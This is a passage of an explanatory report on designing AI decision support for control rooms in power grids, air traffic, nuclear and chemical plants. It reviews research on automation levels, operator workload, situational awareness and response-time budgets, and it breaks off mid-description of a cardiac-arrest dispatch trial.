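# Human-centred design of AI-supported control rooms: cognitive load, situational awareness, response time and stress

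## Control rooms, their operators and the AI now used in them

A control room is where people monitor and direct a large technical system from a distance. Power grids, chemical plants, nuclear reactors, railways and air traffic all depend on control rooms. The operator is the person at the console responsible for the system's state. Operators include grid dispatchers and air traffic controllers as well as the people who run reactors and refineries. Some operators now have AI support, meaning software that uses learned or probabilistic models to detect, diagnose, predict, recommend or act within the operator's task.

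Human-centred design means shaping the room, its software and its procedures around operators' work and limits, then testing the result with them. The central problem with AI support is supervision, because someone has to notice when the software is wrong early enough to act. Whether they can depends on how much they are already processing, how well they understand the situation, how fast they can respond and how much stress they are under.

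### What operators do

Most control-room work is supervisory control, in which automation runs the process and a person monitors it and steps in when needed. In a chemical plant, the clearest case, automatic controllers hold temperatures, pressures and flows at set values, and the operator changes those values or takes over when something drifts. Air traffic control fits this pattern less closely, since controllers still instruct pilots themselves.

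The job consists of monitoring, detecting, diagnosing, planning, acting and checking. Monitoring takes up most of a normal hour. A grid operator watches line loadings, voltages and frequency, compares them with the forecast, and telephones substations about the switching that maintenance crews need. Much of this attention goes to failures that have not happened. The N-1 rule requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any single line or transformer, so the operator keeps assessing which loss would do the most harm and how to respond to it.

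In an upset, the operator has only minutes for the other activities. If a high-voltage line trips, the operator has to notice it, work out what failed and where the power is now flowing, choose a remedy, give the orders, and confirm that the remedy has cleared the overload without causing another. Choosing the remedy is laborious. Drawing on a workshop with grid, railway and air traffic organisations, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* that grid engineers can change how lines connect, shift generation between power stations, limit consumption or draw on batteries. The engineers mostly explore these options by hand, from experience, and test them in a simulator.

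Railway dispatchers follow the same sequence, but they act by changing a train's speed, path or platform. They do this within minutes after an accident, and on a dense network one local change can delay trains far away. In air traffic, a supervisor decides when to split a sector (one block of the airspace) and when to merge sectors again, based on the traffic and who is on shift. The information supervisors use is scattered across several platforms, and Mussi and colleagues found no integrated tool that helps them.

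### Load, awareness, response time and stress

Cognitive load is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that their current tasks take up; "workload" means the same thing. Situational awareness is perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. An operator can perceive without understanding, for example by reading every alarm correctly without realising that they all have one cause.

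Response time runs from the first available sign of a problem to the operator's completed corrective action, so it includes the time taken to notice the problem. Stress is the bodily and mental reaction to demands that seem to exceed what a person can cope with. It depends partly on experience and confidence, so two operators with the same load may feel different levels of stress.

A response time is short or long only relative to the time available. Both are measured from the same first sign of a problem, and the time available ends at the last moment when action can still prevent harm. On an overloaded power line, heat determines that moment, because the metal expands and automatic protection eventually disconnects the line. Grid engineers subtract the time a remedy needs from this deadline to get what they call the last time to decide.

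The four factors affect one another. If a cooling pump stops in a chemical plant, for example, the flow alarm comes first, and within a couple of minutes dozens of temperature, pressure and level alarms follow from equipment downstream. Reading and acknowledging them takes up most of the operator's capacity. Under that load and the stress it brings, the operator may focus on the most prominent alarm, such as high pressure in one vessel, and overlook the flow alarm that points to the cause, which has scrolled off the screen. The operator treats the pressure, but it soon climbs again, and by the time they turn to the pump, starting the spare is no longer enough. This can happen even to a careful operator, and the longer the fault goes untreated, the more alarms it produces, which delays the response further.

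Low load is a problem too. An operator who has watched a stable process for six hours has spare mental capacity but may have stopped keeping track of the process, and AI that takes over more of the routine work will make these uneventful periods more common.

### Five kinds of AI support

What the software does determines what the operator has left to check.

Detection software picks out signs that a person might miss. One example is a tool from Airbus Protect and the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry that transcribes radio speech and flags readback errors, where someone repeats an instruction incorrectly. It was demonstrated in November 2026 at FLY AI, a meeting on AI in aviation hosted by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation (Corry, 2026, *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol*).

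Diagnostic software also identifies a cause, but few examples are in live use. The closest to live use is a troubleshooting tool for nuclear plants, which the American start-up Atomic Canyon was still developing in August 2026, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026).

One example of AI used for prediction is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) switched on in September 2026. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to forecast where demand or weather will strain the airspace hours, days or weeks ahead. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the aim is to reduce delays and cancellations rather than to improve safety. SMART also suggests changes to routes and schedules, so like many real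 systems it both predicts and recommends.

GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch grid operator TenneT, recommends ways to manage congestion, meaning more power than a line can safely carry. Operators can often relieve congestion by opening a switch in a substation to split one electrical junction into two. This moves power onto other lines and avoids paying power stations to change their output. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tool calculates the power flows for many candidate configurations under the forecast, filters them by how long each keeps the grid free of congestion, and combines the remaining ones into plans for the day. The plans differ in how heavily they load the worst line, how much switching they need, how many junctions they split and how long the grid spends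 away from its normal layout.

The operator sees several such plans with their advantages and drawbacks. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GridOptions had eight senior operators as users, and the three who filled in a usability questionnaire rated it easy to use. The tool looks up to 24 hours ahead, and people take every decision and carry out every action. Its core is search and optimisation rather than a model trained on data, so it is a borderline case of AI support. However, TenneT's developers call it AI, and operators have to judge plans that nobody could have worked out by hand in the time available, as they would with a trained model.

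When software acts automatically, the operator's role is to monitor it. Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, uses such a system for control energy, the short-notice adjustments that keep supply and demand equal and the frequency at 50 hertz. Its Optimizer Autopilot forecasts the need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them, while operators regularly check the results. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, an earlier version only made recommendations, and operators hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help increase its use. The company then automated the whole step and ran the new version in live operation between January and May 2025.

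Steiner is a communications manager at Swissgrid, and the account gives no error rates or workload measurements, but it is still instructive. Reading advice takes mental capacity, and a busy operator may have none to spare. Automation solved that problem but left a harder one. Swissgrid said it automated the real-time task because the task exceeds what people can analyse, yet people now have to judge whether the software is doing it well.

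### How far AI had reached by late 2026

AI in live control rooms is used mostly for slower tasks, such as planning the next day, smoothing traffic hours ahead and finding documents. Swissgrid's autopilot is an exception.

Power grids had gone furthest in adopting AI, but *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) described the use of AI decision support in transmission control rooms as "still in its infancy". The paper, written with staff of TenneT and the French grid operator RTE, named GridOptions as one of the first such tools. Britain's system operator, NESO, however, reported that software that optimises the layout of the network was partly developed and in operation at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, with savings of up to $100 million.

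The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. NESO counted layout optimisation of any kind, with or without AI, and found that in most cases a support team runs the simulations and then advises the operators, who therefore don't use much of this software themselves. NESO also found that most development concerns planning within the day or from one day to the next, and estimated that full automation would cost another £50–100 million over several years. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July that the US Energy Department is funding tools to support grid operators in real time, but this funding does not mean that the tools are ready for use in control rooms.

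American nuclear plants differ sharply from TenneT. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon and three industry organisations made an assistant called NIVA (Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant) available to the commercial plants that belong to those organisations. It answers questions by searching regulatory documents, operating records and equipment procedures. Constellation Energy, which has the country's largest nuclear fleet, already uses it, but other plants with access may not. Axios does not describe NIVA as reading live instruments or operating equipment.

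The nuclear industry also makes some use of AI for prediction. Constellation and Southern Nuclear worked with Blue Wave AI Labs on ThermalLimits.ai, which forecasts how close boiling water reactors will come to their thermal limits, the caps on heat output that protect the fuel. Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* reports that the tool won an international award. Such a forecast can inform a decision about the reactor without being connected to the controls. A wrong answer from either tool affects the plant only if a person believes it, so the design problem for now is helping staff check what they read.

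In 2026, AI spread fastest in air traffic control. The FAA started SMART on September 21 around three airports near Washington, and on November 10 announced its extension to all 22 of the country's en-route control centres. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's data and send proposals to a national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to individual facilities, where local managers accept or reject them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), the head of the company that built SMART likewise says that "the machine never makes a decision" and that its users are traffic managers, who look after the flow of traffic as a whole.

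The FAA credits SMART with rerouting 180 flights in its first weeks, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. These figures do not measure controllers' cognitive load or situational awareness, although the Transportation Secretary promised that the system would reduce their stress. The controllers' union told NPR, in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), that it had not helped design, test or implement SMART and could not comment on its effect on the workforce.

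More than two dozen members of Congress had asked in October about staff training, a planned 90-day evaluation and the standard SMART would have to meet before going nationwide. The FAA announced the national extension 50 days after the launch and did not answer their questions in the announcement.

Corry lists European tools for forecasting delays and for balancing flights against airspace capacity, along with digital assistants for controllers. Companies and air navigation services described moving some prototypes from simulation into live operations, but certification remained a critical hurdle.

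There is little evidence for railways. Swiss Federal Railways has a Rail Control System that monitors traffic in real time and suggests alternative routes, and Deutsche Bahn has an automatic dispatching assistant. Leyli-abadi and colleagues mention both in a survey of traffic management, but note that such systems rely mainly on operations research, an older mathematical approach to scheduling. The more ambitious work, in which many learning agents reschedule trains together, was taking place in simulators.

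For process plants, there are more plans than results. In POWER Magazine, Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, describes Yggdrasil, a North Sea oil and gas development for which his company supplies the control systems. The operator, Aker BP, intends to run the three platforms from an onshore control room in Stavanger, with production starting in 2027. It plans to add AI to spot anomalies and schedule work, and hopes eventually to start up at the press of one button. This is a supplier's account, and the site has not yet begun production.

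### Human-centred design as a cycle

Installing a tool and then asking operators to adapt to it is a poor way to find out whether it suits them. The book *Safety by Design* traces many failures in safety-critical systems to inadequate scoping, poor human-centred design, too many alarms and fragmented automation, rather than to technology alone. Two international standards describe a better process. ISO 9241-210 covers human-centred design for interactive systems of any kind. ISO 11064 applies ergonomics to control centres, and its parts cover the arrangement of rooms, workstations, displays and controls, lighting and noise, and evaluation. European law on AI imposes additional duties.

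The cycle begins with a study of the work: who the operators are, what they do in a normal hour and in an upset, whom they talk to, and how much time they have. Swissgrid's first Optimizer shows why time matters, since a tool that needs ten spare minutes is useless to operators who have only two. The team then turns its findings into requirements that can be tested, such as "During an alarm flood, an operator can name the failed pump within two minutes" rather than "The display should be clear". Next, the team produces designs, from paper sketches to prototypes on a simulator, and operators try them on realistic tasks, including some in which the AI is wrong. If a design fails, the team returns to the step where the fault arose, which may be the study of the work itself.

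TenneT took a similar approach. Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that the developers limited the first version of GridOptions to keep development and releases fast. As a result, the tool is not connected to the other systems on the operator's desk, which is left for later versions.

AI makes the cycle harder to complete in two ways. First, once software proposes the plans, the operator's work shifts from searching for plans to judging them. The team can learn how well operators judge plans only from trials with a working prototype, not from studies of how they used to search. Second, retraining can change how a model behaves while the screen stays the same. A good result with last year's version may not hold for this year's, so the team has to test with operators after an update as well as before the first installation.

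## Dividing the work between operator and AI

To decide what the AI should do, the design team starts with a task analysis, a step-by-step account of what operators do, what they need to know and what makes them move on to the next step. The team then decides how much of each step the software takes over. Both stages need care because a task that looks separate on paper may give operators the understanding they need for another.

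### Listing the tasks

The team can watch normal work from beside the console, but serious upsets are too rare to observe this way and have to be reconstructed from logs and interviews or staged on a simulator. For each task, the team notes the time and people involved, what starts the task, what information the operator uses and where it comes from, and what the operator decides and does.

Before automating a task, it also helps to consider what the operator learns by doing it. A chemical plant operator who checks the temperature trends every half hour learns how the cooling system normally behaves, and uses that knowledge when a pump stops. If software takes over the check, the operator has to get that knowledge some other way.

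*Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) provides a worked example from Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles aircraft above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. The researchers watched two controllers for two hours each and discussed their thinking with them when traffic allowed. The researchers then drew flow charts for detecting conflicts, where two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other, and for resolving them.

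To detect a conflict, a controller first compares the altitudes of two aircraft. If the altitudes could conflict, the controller checks whether the tracks converge, and only then compares speeds, which takes more effort. To resolve the conflict, the controller decides whether to act now or wait, recalls a standard solution or works out a new one, checks that it is acceptable and sends the instruction. The charts also show which existing tool supports each step and how much thought the step takes. Comparing altitudes takes very little thought, so automating that step alone would save little effort. Working out a new solution takes the most thought, but controllers rarely need to do it.

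Such charts give a simplified picture of the work. De Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, had difficulty measuring how demanding the different paths through them were, because experienced controllers take shortcuts and do several steps at once. The charts also describe everyday conflicts rather than emergencies, so a team designing for emergencies would have to extend them.

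### Setting the AI's share at each stage

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed the scheme that most researchers now use to describe such a division. It splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Within each stage, the software can do anything from nothing to everything. For the failed cooling pump in a chemical plant, the choices might look like this:

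| Stage | Lower level of automation | Higher level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Lists all alarms in order of arrival | Shows only the alarms it rates as relevant |
| Analysing | Groups alarms that often occur together | Names the failed pump as the cause |
| Deciding | Lists possible remedies | Recommends starting the spare pump |
| Acting | Prepares the command for the operator to send | Starts the spare pump |

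The team can set the level of automation at each stage largely independently of the others. For example, software could diagnose the fault by itself and leave the operator to choose and carry out the remedy. Researchers say a design has a higher degree of automation if it automates later stages or more of the same stage. They cannot use this definition to rank a design that does more of the analysis against one that does more of the deciding.

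Slides published by NASA apply the scheme to a collision-avoidance aid for pilots. At the analysis stage, the aid can display all nearby aircraft or only the one most likely to be a threat. At the decision stage, it can offer a choice between climbing and turning left, or tell the pilot to climb. A pilot who sees a single aircraft has less to read but cannot notice if the software picked the wrong one.

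The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a separate scale for AI in aviation, based on how a system relates to the person using it. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with the user and without any link to decisions. At Level 1, assistance, it helps a person gather information, analyse it or make decisions. At Level 2, people and AI cooperate or collaborate. According to an unofficial summary on the website mefby, in cooperation the AI helps the user reach the user's own goal, while in collaboration the two pursue a shared goal. Level 3 is advanced automation, in which, according to EASA, the person may be at a distance or absent.

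EASA's first proposal for AI rules, published in November 2025, covers Levels 1 and 2. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation.

A designer needs both scales because EASA's levels do not follow the four stages. Level 1 includes both software that sorts data and software that recommends an action. Level 2 extends to systems that "automatically take decisions under human oversight" (EASA, quoted in AIN, 2024). TenneT's GridOptions, which recommends plans and leaves every decision to people, would fall under Level 1 if it were an aviation tool. Experiments suggest that recommending actions carries more risk than only sorting alarms, so a designer who used EASA's levels alone could underestimate the risk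 of a tool like GridOptions.

### The cost of automating the choice of action

The main evidence is a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier experiments) by Linda Onnasch and three co-authors, published in *Human Factors*. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation (DOA). People did better at routine work with more automation, but when the automation failed, those who had relied on more of it did worse. More automation also went with poorer situational awareness. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a later paper by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, explains that this pattern is called the lumberjack effect because the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

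Because few of the experiments had reported the size of their effects, the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). The average was +0.51 for routine performance (16 studies), −0.34 for performance after a breakdown (nine studies), −0.29 for situational awareness and −0.24 for workload. In two of the twelve studies that asked about workload, however, more automation went with a higher load. The averages show how consistently an effect appeared, but not how many seconds or errors a failure would add in a control room.

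People performed much worse after a breakdown when the software went from analysing information to selecting the action. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the average for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers attribute this to people losing the understanding needed to take over when they no longer choose actions themselves. They advise keeping people involved in both deciding and acting wherever a failed takeover would be serious.

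This advice is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thinner than the number makes it seem. Only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary measured performance after a breakdown, and both were by researchers who also wrote the meta-analysis. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. The breakdowns were also complete, so people knew they had to do the task by hand, whereas AI support can fail by giving a wrong answer that looks right.

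In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the pattern with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. Crews ran test procedures on a pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. More automation did not make crews worse at handling a fault, and it improved their situational awareness on the researchers' measure. The researchers concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

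Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the model. A valve failed to close but the support software kept working, and software that helps people manage faults might well help them manage this one. The awareness questions covered which plant values mattered, rather than what those values currently were. The study did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews per condition it might have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest more out-of-the-loop problems (losing track of a process because automation is running it) at higher degrees of automation.

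The dispute has continued. Endsley (2024), whose work on situational awareness underlies much of this research, also rejected the challenge. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can be used to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in essentially unpredictable ways.

The two sides are partly describing different events. More help from the AI may be better when the plant fails and the AI still works, but it may leave the operator worse placed when the AI itself fails. A crew's performance in the first event does not show how it would cope with the second, so the design team has to test both.

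### Taking detection away from the controller

Automating an early stage can also change how people do the later ones. In May 2015, NASA ran a simulation in which software detected conflicts and air traffic controllers resolved them. Eight retired controllers took part, with an average of about 25 years' experience. Each worked alone in one high-altitude sector, where traffic peaked at either 18 aircraft, the normal level at the time, or 22.

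In one condition, the controllers watched the radar and did both tasks, pressing keys when they spotted a conflict. In the other, the screen showed no aircraft until the software found a conflict. The traffic then appeared with the two aircraft highlighted, and vanished once the conflict was resolved. NASA used this blackout to separate the two tasks completely and never meant it as a design for real use.

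In *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues found that controllers gave an instruction within 30 seconds in 59% of cases when they detected the conflict themselves, compared with 49% when the software detected it. The gap was slightly larger in heavier traffic, at 64% against 51%.

Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, in *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, analysed the 60-minute and 20-minute runs separately and found that this apparent advantage of involving the controller almost disappeared in the longer runs (53% against 51%). On average, controllers in those runs were faster when the software detected the conflicts, at 45 seconds against 68, although with eight people this could have been chance. Fatigue may explain the change, since watching for conflicts for an hour is tiring.

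The controllers also rated their workload lower with automatic detection (2.1 instead of 3.1 on a six-point scale in the heavier traffic). They answered questions about the traffic about as accurately in both conditions but took a second longer with automatic detection, a difference that Mercer and colleagues considered of limited meaning. The study therefore only weakly supports the claim in some later papers that automatic detection reduces situational awareness.

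The change in strategy is more useful to a designer than any of these averages. Screen recordings showed that controllers who did both tasks fitted each instruction into a plan for the whole sector, and sometimes waited so that a series of instructions would work better. With automatic detection, they tended to fix each conflict as soon as it appeared. A short response time could therefore reflect either good preparation or very little thought.

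The blackout may have encouraged the quick fixes. If a controller turned an aircraft to avoid a conflict, the screen went dark before it was time to turn the aircraft back, and some controllers found it cumbersome to restore the display. Changing the aircraft's altitude instead avoided this problem. Labels also overlapped when the traffic reappeared, which may have slowed controllers down. A real tool would leave the traffic visible, and this experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would remain.

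### Three versions of an emergency procedure

An experiment in China found a loss of situational awareness even though the software mainly fetched information. In *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021) had 20 nuclear engineering students respond to a simulated steam generator tube rupture, a leak that can carry radioactive coolant out of the reactor's closed circuit. Each student handled the accident three times, using three versions of the same procedures in random order.

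One version of the procedures was on paper. The electronic version showed the pages on a screen, with links between procedures and to the controls. The computer-based version also displayed the readings and equipment needed for the current step. The researchers froze the simulation once in each run to ask the students factual questions about the plant, and the students rated their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire afterwards.

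With the computer-based version, the students performed best and reported the lowest load, but they answered fewer questions correctly than with either of the other versions. They were worse at recalling the plant's state and predicting what would happen next. Their understanding of what the readings meant did not differ significantly between versions, perhaps because it came from their training. Qing and colleagues suggest that the students stopped looking at the other screens once the procedure screen showed them what they needed.

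The load was lower with the software, but of the six NASA-TLX scales, only physical demand differed significantly between the versions. The software had mostly saved the students from searching and switching between pages, which does not necessarily free them to think. The students had no experience of running a plant and worked alone, whereas a crew would handle a real accident. Since the procedures were always right, the experiment could not show whether poorer awareness would have stopped the students from noticing an error in them.

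To get the benefits of such a display, a team could keep the main plant values visible beside the procedure, then ask operators in trials about equipment that the current step does not mention.

### Giving the AI whole cases

In all these designs, the software handles a stage of every case. Another option is to have it handle some cases completely. In air traffic control, software would direct certain flights from entry to exit while the controller directs the rest. Maastricht is developing this approach, in which the software takes the simple, routine flights. In his thesis on it, de Rooij argues that controllers keep practising the complete job on their own flights, and that nobody has to share authority over the same aircraft.

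How much the software reduces controllers' workload depends on which flights it handles. A 1990s proposal put problem-free flights in a separate group, but this relieved controllers only slightly, because they already paid such flights little attention. De Rooij and colleagues concluded that the software must also handle some flights that need active control.

That makes conflicts more likely between an aircraft the controller is directing and one the software is directing. In the Maastricht concept, the controller remains responsible for both and can take back any flight at any time. However, controllers pay less attention to flights they are not directing, so a mixed conflict may surprise them. They then have to look up the other aircraft's route and any instructions it has received.

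There are three main ways to handle a mixed conflict. The controller can resolve it or hand their flight to the software, which then controls both aircraft. The software can propose a solution, which takes effect either when the controller accepts it or when the controller doesn't reject it in time. Or the software can steer its own aircraft around the controller's, which demands the least of the controller but may produce a longer detour than moving both aircraft would.

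In simulations with professional controllers from Maastricht, de Rooij tested how to divide flights between controllers and software. When controllers could choose which flights to delegate, they mostly ignored the on-screen suggestions. Most rejected a geographical split, with one sector for the software and another for themselves, and preferred to divide flights by how much each flight interacted with other traffic. Their complexity ratings for individual flights differed in the middle of the range but agreed well for the simplest and most complex flights, which suggests that one set of rules could serve a whole team.

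The final and most realistic experiment compared allocation by interaction with a simpler split by traffic flow. Controllers preferred allocation by interaction, which was slightly more efficient. They also needed software that could give the same instructions as they did and followed the same agreements with neighbouring sectors, because otherwise the controllers and the software worked against each other.

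Other control rooms could use this division of work only where cases are fairly separate. A grid operator could hardly give half the lines to software, because switching one line changes the flow on the others. Independent batches in a chemical plant would be better candidates, though the air traffic results do not show that it would work there.

### Changing the division with the time left

A fixed division can also be wrong because the same task changes as its deadline approaches. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) distinguishes three periods at TenneT: real time, when operators deal with live conditions; intraday, when they adjust the day's plans to new forecasts; and day-ahead, when they plan for tomorrow. As real time approaches, operators know more about where congestion will occur but have less time to deal with it.

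*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes a different pattern of work for each period. The proposal followed two sessions in which TenneT operators talked through their decisions in the control room.

When a line fails during real-time operation, the AI reports the overload and the operator narrows the search for solutions, for instance to one region and to calculations that take under five minutes. The AI returns a few options and the operator adopts one. Because the operator knows the area, the software does not have to search the entire grid.

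In the intraday pattern, the operator and the AI take turns. The operator fixes the layout of one substation that appears in most of the good plans, and the AI looks for the best additions. If some congestion remains, the operator fixes a second substation and asks again. This produces a set of plans in steps, with later measures ready if the forecast worsens. The AI then keeps recalculating and alerts the operator when a plan is no longer good enough.

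A day ahead, forecasts may differ on where congestion will occur. The operator chooses two that matter, has the AI find remedies for each, and then has it test each remedy against the other forecast. If one remedy works for both, the operator can keep it under review without committing to it yet.

These patterns are design proposals, and Koster and colleagues report no measurements of response time or situational awareness. The real-time pattern is the most doubtful, because the operator has to specify a search when time is shortest. Swissgrid's operators hardly used software that only gave advice, partly because they lacked time. A team adopting the pattern could prepare common searches in advance, so the operator only has to pick one, and should time the whole exchange on a simulator. Adjusting the division to the operator's state, such as high workload, is a separate idea with its own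 difficulties.

### Choosing a first division

The table below gives starting points for each kind of task. They are judgments based on the evidence above, and the team still has to test them with operators. Many tasks fit more than one row. If a task is urgent and its consequences are hard to reverse, for example, the team may have to change the process to gain time rather than choose between the two rows.

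| Task feature | Suggested division | Sign that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| There is too much data to search by hand | The AI gathers and sorts it; the operator can still see the main values and makes the diagnosis | Operators cannot describe equipment that the AI's display leaves out |
| Finding the problem teaches the operator what is needed to solve it | The operator keeps searching, and the AI acts as a second check | Operators fix each problem quickly but cause new ones elsewhere |
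| Several remedies are possible and there is time to compare them | The AI offers options with their drawbacks; the operator chooses | Operators always take the top option, or stop opening the tool |
| A wrong action would be hard to reverse | The operator chooses and starts the action; the AI checks it against limits | Operators confirm actions faster than they could have read them |
| The time available is too short for a person to respond | The AI acts within limits that people set in advance; the operator supervises | Operators cannot tell whether the AI acted correctly, or what to do if it stops |
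| There are many simple cases that rarely affect one another | The AI handles whole cases; the operator handles the rest | Mixed conflicts are common, or operators keep taking cases back |
| The deadline is hours away and forecasts disagree | The AI explores several scenarios; the operator sets the goals and commits late | Operators settle on one forecast early, or plans pile up unread |

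## Checking that the operator has time to respond

A division of work that leaves a decision to the operator works only if the operator has time to make it. The design team can check this early by comparing the time available with the time required, which is its estimate of the response time. Both are measured from the first available sign of the problem. The time available must exceed the time required by enough to allow for slow operators, awkward faults and interruptions.

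### A time budget

With AI support, the operator needs time to notice the alert, read the advice, check it against the plant, decide and act. Checking is the easiest step to leave out of the time budget, because a demonstration with correct advice runs smoothly without it. Leaving it out means assuming that the operator will do whatever the software recommends.

In an invented example, a cooling fault in a chemical plant causes damage after 12 minutes. The AI takes 2 minutes to detect the fault, and nothing else reveals it sooner. The plant takes 3 minutes to react once the operator has acted. The operator therefore has to act by minute 9, which leaves 7 minutes to respond after detection.

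| Step | Normal check (minutes) | Slow check (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reading the advice | 1 | 1 |
| Checking it | 2 | 4 |
| Deciding | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Acting | 1 | 1 |
| **Time required** | **5** | **7** |
| **Margin** | **2** | **0** |

A check can easily take twice as long as planned, for instance if the operator must radio a field worker to confirm a reading. The time budget also helps the team find other ways to gain time. Halving the time it takes to read the advice gains only 30 seconds, while a larger coolant reserve that delays the damage by five minutes helps even if the operator ignores the AI.

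The team should time operators on a simulator, including some runs in which the AI's advice is wrong. It is better to time whole responses and plan for the slow ones than to use the average, since many responses take longer than that. Adding up the slowest time for each step overestimates the time needed, because few people are slow at every step in the same run.

### From a thin margin to an error probability

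Human reliability analysis is a set of engineering methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at a task. Some of these methods treat response time as a spread of values around a median, the time that half of all responses exceed. One formula used for nuclear plants gives the probability of responding too late as

1 − Φ(ln(T/m)/σ)

where T is the time available, m is the median response time and σ describes how widely response times vary. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability.

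Suppose that 5 minutes is the median in the cooling example and σ is 0.4, also an invented value. With 7 minutes available, the two-minute margin shown in the table, about 20% of responses would come too late. If slower checking raised the median to 7 minutes, half would be late. With the median at 5 minutes, the operator would need almost 13 minutes to bring late responses down to 1%.

SPAR-H, a simpler method developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also covers wrong responses. It starts with an error probability of 1 in 100 for a diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for an action. It multiplies these by ten if the time is barely adequate, and treats failure as certain if there is too little time. Other multipliers cover conditions such as stress.

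Both methods are older than the AI support now entering control rooms, and their numbers do not come from operators checking a model's advice. The methods are more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting how often either design would fail.

### Whether AI support saves time

Operators following an emergency procedure have to search for readings and skip steps that do not apply. Software can do much of this work. EGIS (Emergency Guidance Intelligent System), developed in South Korea for nuclear plants, reads live data and shows only the steps that need action. It also shows a diagram of how each fault affects the plant's safety functions. After the initial steps, a neural network designed to work even when sensors are faulty suggests a diagnosis.

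Kang and Lee (2024), in *Insights from Human Performance Experiments Integrating Operator Support Systems in Emergency Situations*, tested EGIS on a simulator with 17 nuclear engineering students. The eight who used EGIS completed the initial response in an average of 2 minutes 47 seconds, compared with 15 minutes 21 seconds for the nine who used paper procedures. The EGIS users omitted one step (a task error rate of 0.56%), and the paper users omitted five (2.48%). Two students misdiagnosed the accident, both of them using paper procedures.

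EGIS users also reported less workload. They averaged 1.9 on the Modified Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is the lowest workload and 10 the highest, while the paper users averaged 5.8. On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, EGIS scored better for mental demand, performance, effort and frustration. But participants worried that such a system could weaken their overall awareness of the plant.

EGIS would probably save less time over computerised procedures than over paper ones, and Kang and Lee point out that the APR1400, a current Korean reactor design, already has computerised procedures. Much of the saving over paper may come from filtering out unneeded steps, which does not require a learned model.

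The follow-up system covers more of the emergency. It adds running scores for the plant's main safety functions and keeps each task on the screen until someone completes it. *Conceptual design of dynamic emergency operating procedural system for NPPs* (Kang and Lee) reports a test in which seven graduate students handled a simulated coolant leak, once with paper procedures and once with the new EGIS. They took an average of 24 minutes 8 seconds with paper and 12 minutes 30 seconds with EGIS. Both runs used the same scenario, so practice may have shortened whichever run came second.

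The error rates of 3.175% with paper and zero with EGIS are not directly comparable, because the researchers could observe 36 tasks per student in the paper runs but only six in the EGIS runs. On those six tasks, the students made two errors in 42 attempts with paper and none in 42 with EGIS, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The more serious gap for a time budget is that these studies do not show how long a student would need to discover that the guidance was wrong. The follow-up study assumed that a separate AI module would supply a reliable diagnosis, and the 2024 experiment included no reported runs with a wrong one. The time of 2 minutes 47 seconds therefore applies only to following good guidance.

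A trial at the emergency medical dispatch centre in Copenhagen was less encouraging. The software monitored emergency calls and updated every second the likelihood that the patient was in cardiac arrest. When it identified a possible arrest, a random draw decided whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, analysed 654 calls about confirmed arrests.

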